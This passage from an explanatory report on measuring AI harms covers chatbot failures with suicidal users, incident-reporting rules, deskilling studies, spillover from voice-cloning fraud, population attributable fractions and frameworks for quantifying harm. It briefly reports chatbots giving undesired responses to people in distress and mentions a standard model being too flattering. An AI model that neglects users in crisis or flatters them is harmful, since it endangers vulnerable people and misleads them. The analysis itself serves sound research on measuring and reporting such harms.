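Other companies' chatbots may also have improved by more or by less than ChatGPT. Transluce found large differences between models. OpenAI's share of users also fell during the two years, which makes the assumption riskier for 2025. Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. Character.AI had far fewer users than ChatGPT, but it is popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known suicide cases.

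The definitions also differ. OpenAI's 0.15% covers explicit planning or intent, while Mengesha and colleagues' question covers anyone seeking support about suicidal thoughts, which would make their exposure estimate too low. But OpenAI's undesired responses include minor lapses, so some of the "failures" may not have encouraged or neglected suicidal thoughts. The estimate also assumes that each person has one such conversation a week and that the 0.15% measured in October 2025 applied throughout the previous 21 months.

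Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. They ran a simulation that assumed each estimate of failures could be wrong by a factor of two and each estimate of exposure by a factor of 1.5. It gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating" and 9.8% to "escalating", in which both exposure and harm per exposure rise. The remaining 31.6% could not be classified.

These percentages are less exact than they look. The error factors are rough judgements. The simulation also treats errors in the four estimates as independent, but Mengesha and colleagues calculated the failures from the exposure figures, so an error in the number of users would affect both and partly cancel out.

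The method is still better than inferring a trend from counts of 2 and 12 news stories, because every assumption is visible and anyone with better data can replace it. If Google published the share of its users who are in distress and a failure rate for ordinary conversations, a researcher could quickly update the estimate. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that harms as private as this one need surveys and company data, because incident reports will never capture enough of them.

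### Objections to mandatory reporting

A regulator would receive more reports than it could handle if companies had to report every sign of distress, which could mean more than a million reports a week from OpenAI alone. Restricting reports to deaths and hospital admissions would reduce the number, but many of these events would have happened without the chatbot.

SB 796 would have dealt with this by requiring reports only of known incidents "linked to the chatbot". That wording reduces the number of irrelevant reports but gives the company a lot of discretion. A more objective rule would require a report whenever the company learns that a user has died by suicide and its records show that the user discussed self-harm in the previous 30 days. Like an adverse event in a trial, the death would be reported regardless of what the company thought had caused it.

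Cost is a more serious obstacle for governments than for large companies. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, when Amazon alone invested $4 billion in Anthropic. Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law, according to JCOTS. A state could save money by adding AI questions to forms that hospitals and manufacturers already use, and by exempting small companies. It could also recover its supervision costs from companies that break the rules, as the Digital Omnibus lets the AI Office do.

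Companies also worry that their reports will be used against them in court. By November 2025, OpenAI was facing five wrongful death lawsuits. Gailmard and colleagues suggest protecting companies from punitive enforcement if they report promptly and have not been wilfully negligent. This could encourage honesty, but a broad immunity would be unfair to bereaved families, who may have no way to hold a company to account except by suing it. A narrower protection would be better. The law could state that filing a report is not an admission of fault, while leaving families free to sue over what the chatbot did.

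Privacy is the hardest problem, because the most useful evidence is often the transcript of a conversation someone had during a crisis. Regulators don't need a transcript for every case. A basic report could give the person's age group, the model version, the amount of use and the outcome. If a pattern emerged, an investigator could ask the user or next of kin for the transcript. Even a report without a name could identify someone in a small town whose death was in the local newspaper, so the public version should leave out exact dates and places.

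A duty to report only known events could also discourage companies from looking for them. A company that follows up with users after a crisis will learn of more deaths than one that never asks, so it will have to report more. To avoid punishing the more careful company, regulators should ask how each company looks for harm and publish the answer next to the number of events it reports.

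## Harms that a count of injured users misses

A count of suicides or hospital admissions among a chatbot's users leaves out a programmer who never learns to debug and a pensioner who loses money to a scammer using a cloned voice. To calculate a number needed to harm (NNH), researchers need a clear event, a person it happened to and a comparison group that wasn't exposed. Some of the harms people worry about most lack at least one of these.

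### Skills and other harms of degree

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code). Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (0.74 standard deviations) and had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

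To turn this into an NNH, somebody has to choose a score below which a programmer counts as harmed. Furukawa and Leucht (2011), in *How to Obtain NNT from Cohen's d*, give a formula for the number needed to treat (NNT) that also works for harm:

NNH = 1 ÷ [Φ(Ψ(p₀) + d) − p₀]

Here p₀ is the share of the comparison group below the cut-off, and d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. Ψ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, and Φ converts a position back into a share.

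| Cut-off | Below it without AI | Below it with AI | NNH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The middle score without AI | 50% | 77% | 3.7 |
| A low score | 10% | 29% | 5.2 |
| A very low score | 2% | 9% | 13.5 |

So the same quiz results give an NNH of 4 or 14, depending on the cut-off. The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but the choice of cut-off also changes the result in real data. In trials of olanzapine, a drug for schizophrenia, Furukawa and Leucht found an NNT of 5.9 when a response meant a fall in symptoms of at least 10%, and 25 when it meant a fall of at least 70%.

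A cut-off also wastes information. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments* raises this objection about trials for Alzheimer's disease. Suppose researchers want to detect a difference in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations, as in the trial in which people gave up AI for two weeks. They need about 1,570 people per group if they compare average scores, but about 4,800 if they compare the share who are "severely lonely", defined as the top 10%.

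For a gradual harm, the difference in average scores is a better headline figure, provided that readers know how big a difference matters. *Patient-reported outcomes in meta-analyses* (Johnston, Patrick and colleagues, 2013) recommends comparing the difference with the smallest one that patients consider important. This comparison can still make a useful drug look useless. In the paper's example, the antidepressant paroxetine lowered depression by an average of 2.5 points on a 50-point scale, when the smallest important difference was 7. Yet it gave about one patient in 11 an important improvement that they would not have had on placebo.

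Researchers can avoid relying on one threshold by plotting, for every possible score, the share of each group that falls below it, as *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* describes.

Whether AI harms learning seems to depend on the task and how people use it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study a new topic and write an essay. On a test without AI a week later, students who had been allowed to use it scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had not. With the cut-off set so that 10% of the comparison group fall below it, these results give an NNT of about 31, whereas the programmers' results give an NNH of 5.2.

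The instructions and pay may explain part of the disagreement. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee. Contractor and Reyes told the students that their main task was to learn, and paid them based on their performance.

In both studies, people who asked AI for explanations tended to do better afterwards than people who had it do the work. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener learners. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found the same pattern in people solving fraction problems. Those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of problems alone, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. The two groups had scored about the same on a short test beforehand, which makes it somewhat less likely that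 keenness explains the difference.

Most of this evidence covers minutes to weeks, as *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) points out, while the worry is about effects over years. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a longer study by Strömberg and colleagues, who used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary school pupils. They estimated that after pupils adopted AI, their homework scores rose and closed-book exam scores fell. A company that measured only homework scores would have reported a benefit. Regular tests without AI would be much more informative.

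### Harm to people who never used the product

If AI makes a doctor less skilled, the patients suffer, but a company that looks for harm only among its users would survey the doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. Their clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of cases before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. That is one fewer patient with a detected adenoma for every 17 examined, with a confidence interval of about 10 to 63.

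*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that critics disputed the finding, arguing that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection and that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly.

A newer Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12, which is compatible with a modest decline but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. However, the two studies measured slightly different things, and the Polish doctors' clinics were still using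 AI for other patients.

With colonoscopy, it is at least clear which patients to count, but with fraud it is harder to decide whom to count. In a town of 100,000 people, for example, 20,000 might install a voice-cloning app, and a few of them might use it to impersonate people's relatives and ask for money. Most users would only have played with the app, but this would have taught them to recognise a cloned voice.

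| | Fraud victims per 10,000 without the app | With the app |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 users | 10 | 20 |
| 80,000 other residents | 10 | 30 |
| Total victims in the town | 100 | 280 |

The app has caused 180 extra frauds, but researchers who compared users with non-users would find 10 fewer victims per 10,000 among the users and conclude that the app protects people from fraud. The comparison is misleading because of *spillover*, which means that one person's use affects other people's risk, so the non-users no longer show what would have happened without the app.

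Researchers can measure the full effect by launching the app in randomly chosen towns, then comparing all residents of those towns, whether or not they use it, with residents of the other towns. In this example they would find 28 victims per 10,000 in the towns with the app and 10 in the rest. To measure the spillover onto bystanders separately, they could offer the app to a random 20% of people in some towns and 80% in others, then compare the people who received no offer with people in towns without the app.

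This takes many more participants, because people in the same town share the same police, banks and local criminals. The sample has to grow by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people measured in each town and ρ is how similar their outcomes are, from 0 to 1. With 1,000 people per town and a ρ of only 0.01, a trial needs about 11 times as many people as one that randomises individuals.

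Randomly assigning towns also works only if the harm stays inside them. A fraudster can phone anyone in the country, so towns without the app would have extra victims too, and the difference between towns with and without it would shrink. Schools may be a better unit for studying sexual deepfakes that pupils make of their classmates. For ethical reasons, a company should randomly assign a new safeguard to schools or regions, not the harmful tool.

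When an AI system harms people who don't use it, the denominator should be everyone who could become a victim. A maker of voice-cloning software, for example, could report known victims per 10,000 residents. It could also report known victims per million cloned voices, so that readers can tell whether a rise in victims reflects more harm per cloned voice or only more use of the tool.

### Small shifts across a whole population

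Spillover contaminates a comparison group, and when everyone is exposed, there is no comparison group. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) gives the example of soft drinking water, which may contribute to heart disease. Everyone in Scotland drinks soft water, so comparing Scots with and without heart disease could not show that the water matters, only what makes some people more susceptible. To detect an effect, researchers have to compare Scotland with places where the water is harder.

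Rose argues more generally that the causes of individual cases can differ from the causes of a population's rate. Marmot applies this to smoking in *Economic and social determinants of disease*. In a study of British civil servants, age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in deaths from lung cancer, because most smokers do not die of it. Yet 95% of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers.

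If every pupil in a country did their homework with a chatbot, we would learn little about how chatbots affect education by comparing pupils within that country.

A useful measure here is the *population attributable fraction* (PAF), the share of all cases that would not have occurred without the exposure:

PAF = (risk in the population − risk if nobody were exposed) ÷ risk in the population

If π is the share of people exposed and RR is the risk ratio, a common way to calculate it is Levin's formula:

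PAF = π(RR − 1) ÷ [1 + π(RR − 1)]

Suppose that 1% of unexposed teenagers become depressed in a year, that heavy use of a companionship app triples this risk, and that using a general chatbot raises it by only a tenth. Suppose also that few teenagers use a companionship app heavily, but almost all use a general chatbot.

| | Heavy use of a companionship app | Use of a general chatbot |
|---|---|---|
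| Share of teenagers exposed | 2% | 90% |
| Risk ratio | 3 | 1.1 |
| NNH over a year | 50 | 1,000 |
| Population attributable fraction | 3.8% | 8.3% |

The companionship app is 20 times as dangerous as the general chatbot when measured by NNH, which is the right figure for a parent whose child uses the app heavily. But a health minister would also need to know that the general chatbot causes more than twice as many cases of depression in total.

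Levin's formula is accurate only if exposed and unexposed people would otherwise have had the same risk. Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction*, show what happens when they wouldn't. In their invented population, high blood pressure multiplies the risk of a disease by 1.5, and people who exercise little are more likely to have both. High blood pressure accounts for 20% of cases, but Levin's formula gives 18.4%. An alternative, Miettinen's formula, gives the correct answer:

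PAF = share of cases who were exposed × (RR − 1) ÷ RR

In the example, 60% of people with the disease have high blood pressure, so the population attributable fraction (PAF) is 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 20%. To use this formula for chatbots, researchers would need to know what share of depressed teenagers use one. Clinics could ask their patients. Both formulas also need a risk ratio adjusted for confounders such as loneliness.

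Estimating what would happen if nobody used chatbots may also not be very useful. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* explains how to compare current exposure with any other pattern. Suppose half of teenagers are light users, 40% are moderate users with 1.2 times the light users' risk, and 10% are heavy users with twice the light users' risk. If the heavy users cut back to moderate use and their risk fell to match, there would be about 7% fewer cases. If everyone became a light user and their risk fell to match, there would be about 15% fewer.

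It is hard to settle whether a technology causes harm once nearly everyone is exposed to it, as the long dispute about social media and teenagers shows. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. He also argues that the harm is partly collective. A girl who quits alone loses touch with friends who are still online, so an experiment in which people quit individually could miss the benefit of a whole class quitting together.

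Sceptics reply that the link between individuals' use and their wellbeing is tiny. Orben and Przybylski found in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019) that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. In a review of Haidt's book for *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers adds that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more than their peers, or in different ways.

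Odgers's objection is strong, and the fact that depression and smartphone use rose at the same time doesn't refute it. But the 0.4% figure is weaker evidence against Haidt than it looks, for the reason Marmot gives about smoking. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. If that correlation were entirely due to use lowering wellbeing, and every teenager's use rose by one standard deviation, the share with wellbeing as low as today's bottom 10% would rise to about 11.2%, or some 12,000 more teenagers per million. We can't tell from the correlation whether use causes any of this, and a harm that falls equally on users and non-users would not show up in it.

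Researchers could get better evidence by changing the exposure of whole groups, for example by randomly choosing which schools ban phones. For chatbots, they can still measure reading, loneliness and exam results in places where few people use them, but probably not for much longer.

Rose's argument also affects what a company should do about a harm. A *high-risk* approach protects susceptible people, for instance by alerting the parents of a teenager whom a classifier flags as suicidal. A *population* approach changes the exposure for everyone, such as by making the standard model less flattering. Rose thought the two usually don't compete, but that finding and controlling the causes of the overall rate should come first. *Sick individuals and sick populations: 20 years later* adds that individual approaches have done less to protect the most deprived communities, and that relying on them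 too much could widen health inequalities.

### Who bears the harm

Suppose a chatbot harms 1,000 of its 100,000 users, all to the same degree. The overall risk is 1% whether those 1,000 are scattered at random or all belong to a group of 5,000 users with a learning disability. In the second case, the risk is 20% for that group and zero for everyone else.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use a similar example to argue that simply adding up harm isn't enough. They start with a definition for one person. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a *default*, the level that the person could reasonably expect. The amount of harm is:

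Harm = (the default or the outcome of the alternative action, whichever is lower) − the actual outcome

If the answer is negative, the harm is zero. When there are several alternatives, they use the one that gives the largest harm.

Suppose a school replaces some lessons with a chatbot, and the default is a score of 60 on the final exam. A pupil who scores 50 but would have scored 70 with a teacher suffers a harm of 10. A pupil who scores 50 but would have scored 55 suffers a harm of 5. A pupil who scores 65 but would have scored 70 loses 5 points but is not harmed, because 65 is above the default.

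Measuring how far each person falls short of a default outcome suits gradual harms well, because it doesn't just sort people into harmed and unharmed. The drawback is that the measured harm depends on the default. In one of the paper's examples, a patient can keep taking a drug that leaves them at half of full health, or have an operation that cures them but might kill them. Suppose the risk of death is 10%. If the default is full health, the drug does more harm (0.5, compared with an expected 0.1 for the operation). If the default is half health because the patient has grown used to it, the drug does no harm and the operation does an expected 0.05.

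A company would be tempted to choose a low default, such as "no chatbot", which may seem neutral. Beckers and colleagues object to making "no treatment" the default in medicine because it implies that a doctor who treats nobody does no harm. Similarly, with "no chatbot" as the default, a company could abruptly shut down a chatbot that thousands of people relied on and claim to have harmed none of them.

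Adding up harm across people assumes that a unit of harm to one person equals a unit to another. It also implies that enough moderate headaches are worse than one early death, which many people reject. To deal with unequal harm, Beckers and colleagues list in advance the groups that need protection. They add a penalty to the total if the average harm in any of those groups exceeds the overall average by more than a set amount.

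In the chatbot example, each harmed user counts as one unit, so the total is 1,000 whether the harm is scattered across all users or concentrated among those with a learning disability. The average across all users is 0.01 in both cases, but when the harm is concentrated, the average in the group with a learning disability is 0.2. If the limit for a group's average is 0.05 and exceeding it adds a penalty of 500, the concentrated harm scores 1,500 and the scattered harm scores 1,000.

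The penalty accounts for harm to a group that an average can hide, but nobody knows how large the penalty should be. It is the same whether a group barely exceeds the limit or far exceeds it, and it doesn't protect groups that nobody thought to list. For a public report, publishing the average harm and the number of people harmed in each group, next to the overall figures, would be simpler and more informative. The company should register the groups beforehand.

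### Harms and benefits of different kinds

Shen and Tamkin's study also found a possible benefit of AI. Every programmer with AI finished the second task within the time limit, while 4 of the 26 without it did not. That is an NNT of 6.5, although the difference could be due to chance with so few people. If a low quiz score is one below the comparison group's 10th percentile, the NNH is 5.2. Dividing one number by the other would be pointless because finishing a task and learning a skill are not equally valuable. A firm might accept the trade to meet a deadline, but probably shouldn't if it is training its future engineers.

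In medicine, patients usually decide whether a treatment's benefit is worth its harm. Olanzapine relieves schizophrenia slightly better than an older drug, haloperidol, but causes one more case of significant weight gain for about every 6 people treated. Furukawa and Leucht imagine a slim patient who would be happy with a 30% fall in symptoms. Olanzapine achieves this in one more patient for every 15 treated (an NNT of 15), which may be worth the risk. An overweight patient with a family history of diabetes might want a 70% fall, for which the NNT is 43, and could reasonably refuse the drug.

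Beckers and colleagues suggest using separate defaults for harm and benefit, with a neutral range in between. In the school example, a score below 60 might count as a harm and one above 75 as a benefit. A company then couldn't cancel out a few pupils' failures by pointing to thousands whose scores rose from 66 to 67.

Another approach is to rank harms by severity without giving them exact values. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) does this for reported AI incidents and concludes that political and physical harms most urgently need attention. Its measure shows how harms are spread across severity levels, not across people, so it can't show whether one group suffers most of them.

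The most useful format is probably a table with one row for each important harm and benefit, showing the extra cases per 10,000 people, how serious they are, how long they last and who experiences them. If a regulator needs a single score, it should publish the weights and show whether different weights would change the decision.

No choice of weights solves the problem when one person gets the benefit and another suffers the harm. Beckers and colleagues discuss a hospital that could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by for his organs. Adding up the benefits favours killing him. But if the default is everyone's current state of health, taking his organs harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody. A patient can decide to risk gaining weight in return for fewer symptoms, but the target of a sexual deepfake gets no benefit and never agreed to the risk. A company should therefore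 report harm to non-users separately and not subtract its users' benefits from it.
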